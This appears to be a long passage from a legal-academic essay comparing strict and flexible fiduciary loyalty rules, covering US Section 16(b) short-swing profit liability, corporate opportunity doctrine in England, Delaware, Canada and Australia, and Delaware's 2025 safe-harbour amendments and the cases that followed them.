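The statute, set out in the US Code's *Directors, officers, and principal stockholders* (2020), applies to a company's directors and officers, and to anyone who owns more than 10% of a class of its registered shares. These insiders are liable for the profit on a purchase and a sale, in either order, within "any period of less than six months". A claimant therefore has to prove the insider's position and the dates, prices and sizes of the trades. The insider is liable even if they knew nothing secret, or meant to keep the shares for years and sold them to pay a hospital bill.

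The insider's short-swing profit goes to the company. Directors might not want to sue a colleague, so if the company has not sued within 60 days of being asked to, anyone who owns its securities can sue on its behalf. The deadline for suing is two years after the insider made the profit.

### Why the drafters wanted a crude rule

Ferdinand Pecora led the Senate's investigation of Wall Street after the 1929 crash. One witness, Chase National Bank head Albert Wiggin, had sold the bank's shares short, which means selling shares he did not own and hoping to buy them back for less. He traded through six private companies. The Business Law Today article *Repeal or Amend Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* quotes Pecora as later saying that abuses like these were the reason for Section 16.

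Thomas Corcoran, the drafters' chief spokesman, told a Senate committee in 1934 that it would be "absolutely impossible to prove" that a director had meant, when he bought, to sell again within six months. He said the law therefore needed a "crude rule of thumb" (quoted by Judge Clark, 1943, in *Smolowe v. Delendo Corporation*). The six-month period substitutes for evidence of what the director intended.

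The defendants in *Smolowe* argued that because the statute's stated purpose is to prevent "the unfair use of information", only insiders who had misused information should pay. Clark replied that the six-month limit would then make no sense, since misusing information is just as unfair after six months. He added that shareholders had rarely won such cases before the Act, partly because they had so much to prove.

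Corcoran's testimony supports the argument from hidden facts better than anything in *Keech* does, because he helped draft the rule and gave that argument as the reason for it. It was not the only reason, however. Elsewhere in his judgment, Clark spoke of preventing any conflict between an insider's "selfish interest" and his duty.

### Lowest price in, highest price out

Seskis and Kaplan, the president and vice-president of a distilling company, each owned about 12% of it. A tax claim had blocked an earlier sale of the company's business. Over six months in 1939 and 1940, both men bought and sold its shares while the company settled the claim for $65,000 and sold its assets for $4 million. Everyone in the case accepted that the two men had acted in good faith, despite timing that looks suspicious. Section 16(b) still required Seskis to pay $9,733.80 and Kaplan to pay $9,161.05.

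To decide which purchases to set against which sales, the court matched the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price, a method that LexPlug's *Smolowe v. Delendo Corporation* describes as designed to maximise recovery. Matching by share certificate would have let an insider with a large holding escape liability by delivering old certificates. Except for 1,700 shares, the certificates the two men delivered were not the ones they had received when they bought. Matching the first shares bought with the first sold would have a similar flaw, because a long-standing shareholder could set each sale against a purchase made years before.

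The method can produce a "profit" for someone who lost money. Suppose that within six months an insider buys 1,000 shares at $20, sells 1,000 at $15, buys 1,000 at $10 and sells 1,000 at $12. She has paid $30,000 and received $27,000.

| Method | Calculation | She owes |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all the trades | $27,000 − $30,000 = −$3,000 | Nothing |
| First in, first out, ignoring losses | $20 with $15 (loss); $10 with $12 (gain of $2,000) | $2,000 |
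| Lowest in, highest out, ignoring losses | $10 with $15 (gain of $5,000); $20 with $12 (loss) | $5,000 |

She owes $5,000 under the *Smolowe* method, so she ends up $8,000 worse off. The sale at $15 came before the purchase at $10, but the statute also covers trades in that order because an insider can profit by selling before bad news and buying back after it.

If she sold because she knew bad news was coming, the $5,000 is a fair measure of what that knowledge was worth. A court does not know whether she did, so it treats every pair of trades as if the insider had used inside knowledge. The rule goes further than an ordinary account of profits, which would not make a fiduciary pay over a gain she never had. Lord Leggatt's objection to deterrence that takes more than the gain could also be made against it.

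### Takeover bidders and the 10% line

In *Reliance Electric v Emerson Electric* (1972), Emerson bought 13.2% of a company in a failed takeover bid. It sold shares until it held 9.96%, then sold the rest two weeks later, all within six months of buying. Section 16(b) covers a large shareholder only if it owns more than 10% both when it buys and when it sells. The US Supreme Court therefore held that Emerson could keep its profit on the second sale, even though it had split the sales to avoid liability. Intent is also irrelevant when the section does cover an insider's trades, so an innocent insider is still liable.

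In *Kern County v Occidental* (1973), the US Supreme Court looked beyond the literal wording of Section 16(b). Occidental had bought more than 10% of the Kern County Land Company in a takeover bid, but the company arranged to merge with Tenneco instead, which would turn Occidental's holding into Tenneco shares. Less than a month after its first offer, Occidental gave Tenneco an option to buy those shares at a date more than six months after the offer had expired. Occidental made about $19 million. If either the exchange of shares or the option was a "sale", Occidental had sold within six months of buying. The court held that neither was, because Occidental had not relied on an insider's information and the deals gave no opportunity for the speculation that Congress wanted to stop.

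This let courts use some judgment again, but they still do not inquire into motive. Under *Gold v. W Sloan*, which applied the test to another merger, a court asks whether the defendant had, or was likely to have, access to inside information, not whether he used it. A judge can often infer access from the defendant's role in the negotiations, and a hostile bidder is unlikely to have had much. The test is still less certain than comparing two dates, and courts use it only for unusual transactions such as exchanges of shares in a merger. Liability for an ordinary cash purchase and sale remains automatic.

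Investors still plan around the 10% line. Freewritings' *Blockers and Beyond* (2026) describes a claim for more than $310 million by the successor to the bankrupt retailer Bed Bath & Beyond against an investor. The investor held securities convertible into shares, but its contracts barred any conversion that would take its holding above 9.99%. On 7 July 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that these limits were effective, so the investor had never become an insider.

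In *Roth v. LAL Family Corp* (2025), a shareholder tried to match share sales by the controlling shareholders of Estée Lauder and Altice USA with the companies' own share purchases. The Second Circuit rejected this, and the Eleventh Circuit reached the same result ten days later. One Second Circuit judge agreed only on narrow grounds. He warned that people who control a company could use inside information to make "huge profits" this way, and suggested that Congress or the regulator might act.

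### Large shareholders as fiduciaries

Directors and officers already owe their company a duty of loyalty, but a hedge fund that buys 11% of its shares has not undertaken one. Section 16(b) still treats the fund as a fiduciary, though only for short-swing profits. This treatment became important when defendants began to argue that short-swing trading injures nobody.

The Second Circuit's *Packer v. Raging Capital Management, LLC* (2024) arose from trading in 1-800-Flowers.com. Brad Packer, a shareholder, sued after the company declined to, alleging that an investment firm and its fund had bought and sold more than 1.5 million shares within six months while they owned over 10%. Kramer Levin's *Second Circuit Addresses Disgorgement of Short-Swing Profits by Hedge Funds* puts the profit at nearly $5 million.

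In 2021 the US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v Ramirez* that a claimant in federal court needs a concrete injury resembling a harm courts have traditionally recognised. The trial court dismissed Packer's case because it thought Section 16(b) guards only against a risk that someone will misuse information. The Second Circuit reversed, comparing short-swing trading to a breach of fiduciary duty. On this view, the injury is the loss of the company's right to the insider's loyalty and to the profit.

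The court relied on Judge Learned Hand's judgment in *Gratz v Claughton* (1951). Hand accepted that the rule catches people with no inside information, but noted that the same is true of the self-dealing rule for trustees. If claimants had to prove an advantage, he wrote, enforcement would be "so encumbered as to defeat its whole purpose". The comparison supports the rule's strictness better than it explains why a large shareholder should owe the duty of loyalty that Congress imposed.

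The Supreme Court declined to review *Packer* in November 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines 1-800-Flowers Case Over Investor Standing* (2024) reported, and denied a similar petition in June 2025. In June 2026 it decided a related question, ruling that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can recover a fraudster's profits without proving that investors lost money, according to Sherman's *Supreme Court upholds broad reading of SEC authority to recoup ill-gotten gains* (2026).

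### Whether the rule changes what insiders do

Mergers offer a good test of whether Section 16(b) deters insider trading. The buyer usually pays more than the market price, so managers who know a merger is coming have a reason to buy shares. But the merger forces them to give up those shares, so anyone who bought within the previous six months cannot avoid a matching sale. Agrawal and Jaffe (1995), in *Does Section 16b Deter Insider Trading by Target Managers*, studied mergers from 1941 to 1961, when nobody enforced any other law against insider trading. They found that managers' purchases fell significantly before the announcement, which is consistent with deterrence.

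However, the managers did not cut their sales. A manager who expects a takeover can profit by postponing a sale, without liability under Section 16(b). If the managers were eager to exploit what they knew and only the rule kept them from buying, they should have sold less. Some may have known too little or had other reasons not to trade.

Later managers did postpone sales. *Insider Trading in Takeover Targets* (Agrawal and Nasser, 2012) compared insiders' trading at about 3,700 takeover targets from 1988 to 2006 with trading at companies that were not targets, and with the same insiders' trading a year earlier. Insiders bought less than usual before the takeover announcement, but reduced their sales even more. In the six months before the announcement, the dollar value of net purchases by officers and directors rose by about 50%. Purchases appear in public reports and may lead to a lawsuit,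 whereas a decision not to sell leaves no record. The authorities were also enforcing other insider trading laws by then, so the fall in purchases cannot be attributed to Section 16(b) alone.

Some insiders wait for the six months to pass. Cziraki and Gider (2019), in *The Dollar Profits to Insider Trading*, examined 644,643 trades between 1986 and 2013. Insiders were 104% more likely to complete a purchase and sale just after the six-month mark than just before it, and the later trades earned more than twice as much. Part of that difference might not reflect secret information, because only insiders with a profit have a reason to wait. But insiders who had once closed a trade just after six months also made higher returns on later trades, which suggests that some were unusually well informed or keen to profit. These insiders made up 0.5% of the sample, and their median abnormal profit was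 about $2,500 a year, compared with $464 for all insiders.

White (2020), in *Insider Trading*, used a gap in the rule to see what insiders might do without it. Courts match trades only within one class of shares, so an insider can buy a company's class A shares, sell its class B shares a month later and keep the profit. White found 1,056 such pairs of trades at 41 companies between 1996 and 2013. In the 733 pairs that began with a purchase, insiders beat the market by 11% to 14% on average over about 105 days. Ordinary purchases by chief executives and finance chiefs beat it by about 4% over a year. In 30 of the 323 pairs that began with a sale, insiders avoided a large piece of bad earnings news, far more often than chance would explain.

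This is the best evidence that the other laws would not be an adequate substitute if Congress repealed Section 16(b), but the sample is unusual. Reading International alone supplied 432 of the pairs, though White got similar results without it. The sample also includes only completed pairs, so it omits insiders who bought, saw the price fall and kept their shares, which could exaggerate the returns. The median gain was less than $200 a pair, and White thinks most of these insiders were probably not exploiting secrets.

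Together, the studies show that insiders adjust their trades to the rule. They do not show how much informed trading the rule prevents overall, because some insiders wait, keep shares they would have sold, or trade in another class.

### Innocent trades and patient insiders

Critics object that the rule discourages honest trades. *Insider Trading Deterrence Versus Managerial Incentives* argues that each time courts extend Section 16(b) to a new kind of transaction, they deter some harmless ones. Managers respond by buying fewer of their company's shares and taking less of their pay in a form tied to the share price. Shareholders lose if such holdings make managers work harder for them. Bans commonly have this drawback, but unlike a trustee who wants to buy the trust's house, an insider can avoid liability by waiting.

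The rule also misses a director who buys on secret news and sells after seven months. Waiting is risky because other news may wipe out the gain, but a valuable enough secret is worth that risk. The rule doesn't reach a friend whom the director tips off either, much as Gulliver's friends kept their profits in *Regal*.

For these cases American law relies on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud that has no time limit but requires proof that the insider knowingly used important private information. White reports about 50 SEC insider trading actions a year under the rule and about 30 class actions by investors, roughly half of which courts dismiss. Some scholars think the rule makes Section 16(b) unnecessary, and there have been three serious campaigns for repeal, the last in 1995. Rule 10b-5 can reach the patient director if someone finds the evidence, but only Section 16(b) recovers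 quick profits without such evidence.

### Public reports and private trusts

Breaches of Section 16(b) are much easier to discover than breaches of trust. Insiders must report each trade within two business days, and the SEC must put the report online by the end of the next business day. Share prices are also public, so anyone can calculate what an insider owes.

White describes how some lawyers make a living by searching insiders' trading reports for short-swing profits, arranging for someone to buy a single share in the company, and writing to ask for the money back. They usually receive between 10% and 50% of what the company recovers. The insider has no real defence, so most cases settle before anyone files a lawsuit.

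Mr Poole's grandson has none of this help. No website lists a trustee's purchase of a trust's house, and a stranger cannot buy a small share in the trust in order to sue. Publishing every family trust's dealings would make discovery more likely but would greatly reduce families' privacy.

Because discovery is so likely, taking the profit once, without a multiplier, should deter most short-swing trading that insiders report. The reports work less well against someone who trades through another person's account. Agrawal and Nasser had to assume that insiders reported every trade and did not use third parties.

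The Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act of 18 December 2025 requires directors and officers of foreign companies with shares registered in the United States to report their trades, but it does not extend Section 16(b) to them. Proskauer's *Section 16 Short-Swing Liability Rules Likely To Be Extended* (2025), published the day the Act became law, had predicted that short-swing liability would reach foreign companies too. The SEC's *Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act Disclosure* (2026), the rule that put the Act into effect on 18 March 2026, keeps these insiders exempt from paying over short-swing profits. The rule covers about 1,112 companies. The SEC also excused some insiders from duplicate reporting.

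The SEC expects publicity to discourage some trading on inside information, but acknowledges that Section 16(b) gives American insiders another reason to refrain. A foreign director's quick profit is now easy to see, but taking it away still requires proof that he misused information. In a few years, economists may be able to compare American and foreign insiders and estimate how much the strict rule deters such trading beyond the effect of disclosure, although foreign companies differ in other ways, such as more concentrated ownership.

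## Strict and flexible rules on corporate opportunities

Section 16(b) works partly because insiders' trades appear in public reports, but no such report shows when a director takes business that the company might have won. A corporate opportunity is potential business that a director or officer must leave to the company unless the company agrees otherwise. English, American, Canadian and Australian courts all recognise such opportunities, but they disagree about which ones belong to the company and whether a director may take one that the company could not have used.

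Suppose Nora Webb is a director of a company that repairs bridges. A county council engineer, who knows her through the company's work, tells her that the council wants six bridges repaired. The contractor must put up a £2 million bond, and the company's bank has already refused to lend it any more. Webb says nothing to the board. She finds a private investor, wins the contract through a firm of her own and makes £500,000. The company finds out and sues her for the profit.

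### Cooley, Bhullar and section 175

Webb would lose in England. The directors in *Regal* had already argued unsuccessfully that their company lacked the money, and in *Industrial Development Consultants v Cooley* (1972) the company had almost no chance of getting the work. Cooley, an architect, was its managing director. The company wanted to design depots for the Eastern Gas Board, but the board's deputy chairman disliked firms of that kind and turned it down. He later approached Cooley privately and told him he might get the work if he were free of his employer. Cooley told the company he was ill, obtained his release and took the contract.

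Mr Justice Roskill estimated that the company would have had no more than a 10% chance of winning the contract if Cooley had done his duty. Compensation for losing that chance would have been small, but the judge ordered Cooley to hand over the whole profit. Under the strict rule, the remedy did not depend on what would have happened without the breach, even though the judge was able to estimate it.

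In *Bhullar v Bhullar* (2003), two branches of a family owned a company that ran shops and held property. They had fallen out and agreed in principle that the company would buy no more investment property. Two of the directors then bought a building next to one the company owned, without telling the others. One of them had happened to notice that it was for sale. The Court of Appeal ordered them to transfer the building to the company at the price they had paid. Lord Justice Jonathan Parker applied the test that Lord Upjohn had used to excuse Boardman, whether there was a "real sensible possibility" of conflict, and thought there plainly was. Whether the company could or would have bought the building did not matter.

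Section 175 of the Companies Act 2006 now states the rule that directors must avoid situations in which their interests conflict, or possibly may conflict, with the company's. The rule applies in particular to exploiting an opportunity, even one the company could not have used itself. After a director resigns, it still covers opportunities she learned of while in office. There is no breach if the situation cannot reasonably be regarded as likely to produce a conflict, but this exception would not protect a director of a bridge company who takes a bridge contract for herself.

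The Act did make permission easier to get. In *Regal*, Lord Russell had referred to approval by a shareholder resolution. Under section 175, the other directors of a private company can authorise the conflict unless its constitution prevents it, while those of a public company can do so only if its constitution gives them that power. The votes of Webb and any other interested director do not count. If Webb relies on authorisation, she has to show that she obtained it. The directors who gave it still owe their own duties to the company, so a judge may have to decide whether they acted in good faith, but does not have to decide whether the company could have raised £2 million.

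### Guth, Broz and advance waivers in Delaware

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, makes the company's finances part of the test. In *Guth v Loft* (1939), the president of a chain of sweet shops acquired the rights to Pepsi-Cola after its owner went bankrupt, and used the chain's money, staff and premises to build up the drink. The Delaware Supreme Court made him give his Pepsi shares to the chain. The court asked whether the chain was financially able to take the opportunity, whether the opportunity was in its line of business, whether it had an interest or reasonable expectancy in the opportunity, and whether taking the opportunity put the president in conflict with the chain. It also considered whether the offer had come to him personally or as an officer.

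Guth lost so clearly that the case barely tested these factors. *Broz v Cellular Information Systems* (1996) was closer. Broz owned one mobile phone company and was a director of another, CIS. A broker offered Broz's own company a licence to operate in part of Michigan. He had not offered it to CIS, which had recently emerged from bankruptcy and was selling its own licences. CIS's chief executive told Broz that CIS was not interested, and other directors later testified to this. But a company called PriCellular was about to take over CIS, and it wanted the licence too. Broz outbid PriCellular, whose takeover of CIS closed nine days later. CIS, under its new owner, then sued him.

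The trial judge found against Broz, partly on the ground that Broz should have considered what CIS would want after the takeover. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because CIS could not have afforded the licence and had no plans to buy any, and because Broz did not have to guess at the wishes of a buyer whose takeover might never go through. The court added that he did not have to present the opportunity formally to the board, although doing so would have protected him.

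Webb would have a real defence in Delaware. The work was in the company's line of business and reached her through its contacts, but the company's bank had refused to lend. The court would have to decide whether another bank or an investor would have provided the bond. Webb was one of the people who should have been looking for one, but once she decided to take the contract, she had a reason not to look. In *Regal*, Lord Wright gave this kind of uncertainty as a reason for not asking the question. In Delaware, the company generally has to show that the opportunity was its own before the director has to justify taking it, so some of the uncertainty counts against the company.

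Since 2000, section 122(17) of Delaware's company statute has also let a company use its charter or a board decision to give up in advance its claim to specified opportunities or whole classes of them. According to *Disloyal Managers and Shareholders' Wealth* (Fich, Harford and Tran, 2023), lawmakers wanted to help small companies raise money from venture capitalists and others with interests in several businesses. For example, an investor who puts a director on the boards of three bridge companies cannot promise every bridge project to all three.

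With a waiver, the court mostly has to read a document and decide whether it covers the contract. The company has judged a type of deal without seeing the particular deal, as a settlor does when letting a trustee buy at a valuation. Webb would be safe if the waiver covered her and this kind of work, even if she had told nobody.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's leading cases on corporate opportunities differ in strictness. In *Peso Silver Mines v Cropper* (1966), a prospector offered mining claims to a company that was short of money, and its board turned them down in good faith. Some weeks later the company's geologist invited Cropper, its managing director, to join a group buying the claims. After a change of control, the company demanded his shares in the venture. The Supreme Court of Canada let him keep them because the board had honestly refused the claims and he had received the later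 offer as an individual.

In *Canadian Aero Service v O'Malley* (1974), two senior officers had worked for years to win their company a contract to map Guyana from the air. They formed their own company, resigned, bid against their former employer and won. Mr Justice Laskin held them liable without requiring proof that the employer would otherwise have got the contract. He listed factors for a court to weigh, including the officer's position, how specific and mature the opportunity was, how the officer learned of it, how much time had passed and why the officer had left.

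These factors give the judge more discretion than section 175 does, but most of them concern events that leave records. Webb's case looks much more like O'Malley's than Cropper's, because her board never had the chance to refuse the opportunity.

Australian courts ask whether there was a real sensible possibility of conflict. A board's decision can remove that possibility, as in *Queensland Mines v Hudson* (1978), which the Privy Council decided on appeal from New South Wales. A managing director had obtained licences to explore for iron ore in Tasmania. The company ran into financial trouble, and its board, knowing the facts, gave up the project. He carried on at his own risk and eventually earned large royalties. The Privy Council let him keep them because either the venture had ceased to be the company's concern or the company had consented. Webb could cite the refused loan as evidence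 that no conflict was likely, but a judge would probably reply that the board had not given up the bridges.

| System | What the company must establish | What Webb could prove in answer | Effect of the company's lack of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | She was a director, and the contract raised a possible conflict | Authorisation by uninterested directors, or shareholders' informed consent | None |
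| Delaware, no waiver | The opportunity was the company's under the *Guth* factors | The board refused it, or taking it was fair | Can defeat the claim |
| Delaware, with a waiver | As above | The waiver covered her and the contract | Usually irrelevant |
| Canada | The opportunity was the company's, on all the circumstances | An honest refusal by the board, or consent | One circumstance among several |
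| Australia | A real sensible possibility of conflict | Informed consent | Evidence of how likely a conflict was |

Delaware's approach allows some useful projects to go ahead that a fearful English director might abandon. But the English director can ask her colleagues for permission, which takes only a board meeting. If they let her have the contract, section 175 does very little harm. If they refuse, their refusal suggests that the company valued the opportunity. The argument for letting her prove the company's inability to pay is strongest when no disinterested director is available to ask.

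### Delaware's safe harbours for conflicted deals

In March 2025 Delaware changed its law to rely more on approval by other people. Senate Bill 21 (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code*, 2025) rewrote section 144 of the state's company statute, which deals with conflicted transactions. Some companies had been reincorporating in other states after decisions against directors and controlling shareholders, and lawmakers wanted to keep the rest from leaving.

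Under the amended section, a court cannot award damages against a director over a conflicted deal, or undo it on the ground of the conflict, if any of three conditions is met:

- The board or a committee knew the material facts, and a majority of its disinterested directors approved the deal "in good faith and without gross negligence".
- A majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approved it, after full information and without coercion.
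- The deal was fair to the company and its shareholders.

If most of the board is conflicted, the first route requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors. Similar routes cover deals with a controlling shareholder, but a buyout that takes the company private needs approval from both the committee and the shareholders unless it is fair.

The change was largest for controlling shareholders. According to an assessment of Delaware law on Mondaq, approval used to shift to the claimant only the burden of showing that the deal was not entirely fair. The judge still examined the price and the bargaining. Now approval by either group can end most such claims.

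The section covers acts "involving or between" a company and its directors. A board's decision to let Webb have the bridges would arguably qualify. Neither approval route would protect her secret purchase, because nobody who could have approved it knew the facts.

### What the judges still examine

Shareholders challenged SB 21 as an unconstitutional limit on the Court of Chancery's powers, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Rutledge v Clearway* on 27 February 2026 (*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026). The Court of Chancery still decides whether a deal met the law's conditions.

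Much then depends on who counts as disinterested. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, the director is presumed disinterested, and a claimant can rebut that presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Vice Chancellor Lori Will first interpreted those words in *Ayers v Foley* in June 2026. A shareholder of Fidelity National Financial had challenged a grant of shares to its founder and chairman. According to Bouchard, Darby and Lu's *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, the shareholder pointed to shared board seats, joint investments in sports teams and other business ties, which Will found insufficient. A compensation committee had also negotiated the grant down, and a second committee had reviewed it.

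She treated the directors' own pay differently. They had approved it themselves without asking the disinterested shareholders, so their only defense was that it was fair, and the claim survived against the directors who had voted for it. Judges therefore still examine the merits when no disinterested person has done so.

In July, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge to new borrowing by the student lender MPower Financing. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* reported that the court held the safe harbour protected the deal, which would give two hedge funds control. In August, the court declined to dismiss *Dodiya v Franklin*. The chief executive of Whole Earth Brands had allegedly leaked confidential information to his father's company, which was trying to buy Whole Earth. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First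 Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026), the board discovered the leak and the chief executive refused to sign a confidentiality undertaking. He stepped down as chief executive but stayed on the board, where he began to receive confidential papers again and passed more of them on.

Will assumed these allegations were true in deciding whether the case could continue. A disinterested majority had approved the sale, but its failure to stop a known leak might have been grossly negligent. The shareholders' vote did not help the defendants, because the company had told shareholders that the former chief executive was receiving nothing. Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) quotes her view that disinterested approval is "necessary" but "not sufficient", and that a court also looks at how the board "informed itself, deliberated, negotiated, and reached its decision". Most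 of the directors still escaped liability because the company's charter excused them from damages for carelessness.

Minutes and emails can show carelessness fairly well, but good faith is harder to establish. Good faith decided the Cloudflare case in October, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster blocked the company's plan to reorganise its shares so that its two founders would keep voting control. He found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*.

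Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, attack the ruling. They point out that Laster found the committee independent and not negligent, with "all the outward signs of diligent and careful effort", but say he inferred a "controlled mindset" partly from the directors' use of the messaging app Signal and the chief executive's temper. Earlier Delaware cases had required a knowing failure of duty before a court could find bad faith. Laster has allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate appeal.

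Sonnenfeld and Tian are partisan, and a 142-page judgment probably rests on more than an app and someone's temper. Still, their complaint identifies the difficulty. A judge who reviews a committee's good faith has the same trouble detecting misconduct by the people who approved the deal as Lord Eldon had with trustees.

In the Zuora buyout, the process satisfied the court. InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026) reports that a special committee met 32 times over five months and that holders of 58% of the unaffiliated shares voted for the deal. Chancery dismissed the claim on 4 December 2026. It also distinguished the statute from *MFW*, an older line of cases under which a controlling shareholder promises both approvals before bargaining starts. Following *MFW* removes the breach itself, but the statute gives only "remedial immunity",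 so the breach remains even though the fiduciary pays nothing. The difference matters to an outside buyer like Silver Lake because the statute preserves claims for helping a fiduciary commit a breach.

In many cases, disinterested approval replaces the judge's inquiry into the price and the fiduciary's motives. In others, the judge examines the approvers instead. Their meetings and advice are usually easier to examine than a director's private plans, but this helps only if the approvers have less at stake than the director.

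The same Act made evidence of directors' motives harder to get before a lawsuit. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), in *New Day, New Rules*, explain that shareholders can inspect a listed set of formal records, such as minutes and independence questionnaires. To see emails as well, they must prove a "compelling need" by "clear and convincing evidence". A shareholder who has sued can still demand documents, but only if the claim survives a motion to dismiss, and that may require particular facts about the directors. A committee that keeps proper minutes but defers to a founder in private messages is now better protected than one that keeps careless formal records.

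### What happened after companies could waive the duty

Delaware's waivers of corporate opportunities have been in use long enough to study. Rauterberg and Talley (2017) first studied them systematically in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*. Waivers were hard to find because companies could put them in charters, bylaws, board resolutions or contracts. Rauterberg and Talley trained a machine-learning program to search millions of filings by listed companies over the 22 years to January 2016, according to Columbia Law School's *The Ties Between Loyalty and Shareholder Value*. Their findings contradicted the common belief that few companies used waivers and that those that did harmed their shareholders.

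This is good evidence that waivers are common, but weaker evidence that they raise a company's value. Companies choose whether to adopt a waiver, and those with the most to gain from a venture capitalist's money are the most likely to do so. If investors react well to news of a waiver, they may be responding to the prospect of that funding rather than to the waiver itself.

Fich and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying changes in the law instead of companies' own choices. Nine states passed waiver laws at different times between 2000 and 2016, so the researchers could compare companies before and after a law with companies that it had not yet affected. Their data covered 9,692 American companies from 1996 to 2017. Research spending and the number and value of patents fell in the year after a law passed and stayed lower. More inventors left than usual, and the most talented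 moved to start-ups. Investors valued an extra dollar of company cash at 7 to 12 cents less than before. Share prices also reacted worse when companies announced acquisitions, which the researchers read as a sign that the buyers had lost opportunities to grow on their own.

Small companies' share prices rose when the laws passed and their accounting returns improved, while returns at large companies fell. The harm was smaller where managers owned more shares or the board had more independent directors.

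The two studies are compatible, because a company may gain from a waiver it negotiates with an investor while large companies lose from a law that lets any board grant one. However, Fich and colleagues measured the effect of the laws, whether or not a company had adopted a waiver. Most inventors are not directors or officers, so a waiver for fiduciaries could affect them only indirectly, for example if a departing executive recruited them. Something else that changed in the same states could explain part of the result.

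Both studies compare an already flexible American rule with permission for companies to waive it, so they do not test a strict rule like section 175 against Delaware's *Guth* test. The results suggest that some duty is worth having in a large company, and that its value depends on what other monitoring there is. They do not show whether a court should consider Webb's evidence about the bond, because neither study measured how often courts reach the right answer.

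### Markets, independent directors and the power to sell

American company law originally followed the trust rule, which let a company undo any deal with its own director, but abandoned it during the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Langbein gives several reasons why this was safer for companies than for trusts. Directors are often also suppliers, lenders or customers, so more of their conflicted deals benefit both sides. A board has other members who can judge a conflicted deal, whereas American trusts usually have one trustee. Shareholders can sell their shares, and a badly run company may attract a takeover bid, but most beneficiaries cannot leave a trust and nobody can bid for a trusteeship.

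Shareholders' power to sell is the weakest explanation. A shareholder who has never heard of Webb's contract has no reason to sell, and one who sells after the news breaks gets a price that already reflects the loss. Many companies have no market for their shares. Neither the Bhullars nor MPower's shareholders could sell to the public, yet the Delaware safe harbour applied to MPower. British shareholders can sell as easily as American ones, but section 175 still gives a director no defence that the company was too poor to take the opportunity.

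The presence of independent colleagues explains more of the flexibility in corporate law than shareholders' ability to sell. Section 175 and section 144 differ in many other ways, but both let uninterested directors approve a conflict. Langbein notes that English trust deeds, which often appoint several trustees, have begun to do the same by letting the unconflicted trustees approve a deal that another trustee has fully disclosed. The beneficiaries of these trusts still cannot sell their interests. The evidence that independent boards reduced the harm from waiver laws also supports this explanation.

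However, Langbein quotes the company-law scholar Melvin Eisenberg's warning that directors are unlikely to treat a colleague as warily as they would a stranger. That is a reason to keep some review of the approvers' good faith, as Delaware has done, though it is hard to prove. It is also a reason to insist that Webb tell the board about the bridges before she bids. Her colleagues may be too kind to her, but unlike a court that hears about the contract two years later, they can ring the council, try another bank or ask for a share of the profit.

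## Competing justifications for the strict rules

English law would make Nora Webb hand over her profit on the bridges even if her company could never have done the work, while Delaware law might let her keep it. Which answer is better depends on what the strict rules are for. Lord Eldon defended them because courts could not discover the truth about what trustees had done. Later writers have given other reasons, some of which would still apply even if a court knew all the facts.

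### Facts hidden from the court

In Licht's version of Eldon's argument, a fiduciary always knows more than the principal or any judge. Economists usually suggest that the principal do the job herself, or use a contract that leaves the agent no discretion, such as a loan with fixed repayments. Neither helps here, because people appoint fiduciaries to use discretion on their behalf. Licht thinks hidden information does more harm than selfishness. Custom and social pressure can make people less selfish, but a beneficiary still has no means of finding out what is hidden from her.

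On this argument, an honest trustee loses because the court cannot tell him from a dishonest one. Its weakness is that it depends on how much the court can learn from the evidence. In *Kilmer*, the judge undid the sale even though he did not doubt the executors' motives or the price. Licht replies to Langbein that some facts stay hidden however good the procedure. That supports a general rule, but it does not show that anything important was hidden in *Kilmer*.

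### Protecting the fiduciary's other duties

Besides loyalty, a fiduciary owes duties that many other people owe, such as a duty to take care or to perform a contract. Conaglen, in *Fiduciary Loyalty*, argues that the strict rules exist to make fiduciaries more likely to perform those duties, by keeping away influences and temptations that might distract them. A ban on drink-driving similarly makes careful driving more likely, and a drunk driver breaks it even if he gets home safely.

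Conaglen's main example is *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie*. Blaikie, a director of the railway, had to buy iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails in place, and bought them from a firm in which he was the principal partner. His duty to get the lowest price for the railway conflicted with his interest in selling at the highest. For Conaglen, the no-conflict rule protected Blaikie's ordinary duty to bargain well.

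Conaglen justifies the strict rules as a way to reduce the risk of a breach before it happens, so his reason does not depend on breaches being hard to prove afterwards, as Eldon's did. Critics have questioned whether there is always another duty for the rules to protect. Lee, in *In Search of the Nature and Function of Fiduciary Loyalty*, points out that the directors in *Regal* had no duty to buy the extra shares for the company or to guarantee the rent. The trustee in *Keech* had a duty to seek a renewal for the child, but he had apparently asked for one and still lost the case.

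Conaglen can answer most of these objections. He does not hold that performing the non-fiduciary duty excuses a fiduciary, and in *Keech* the rule gave trustees a reason to make a sincere request to the landlord to renew the lease for the beneficiary. The directors in *Regal* had no duty to buy the shares, but they had to decide how the company would raise £5,000, and the prospect of buying shares themselves could have distracted them from that decision.

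*Swindle v Harrison* (1997), another of Lee's examples, is harder for him to explain. Solicitors were handling the paperwork for Mrs Harrison's purchase of a hotel. When a loan she was counting on fell through, they lent her money without telling her they were making a profit on it. They had done the paperwork properly and told her to take independent advice about the loan, but the Court of Appeal held that they had broken their fiduciary duty. The loan lay outside the work she had hired them to do, so it is difficult to say which ordinary duty the rule was protecting.

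### Making an example of honest fiduciaries

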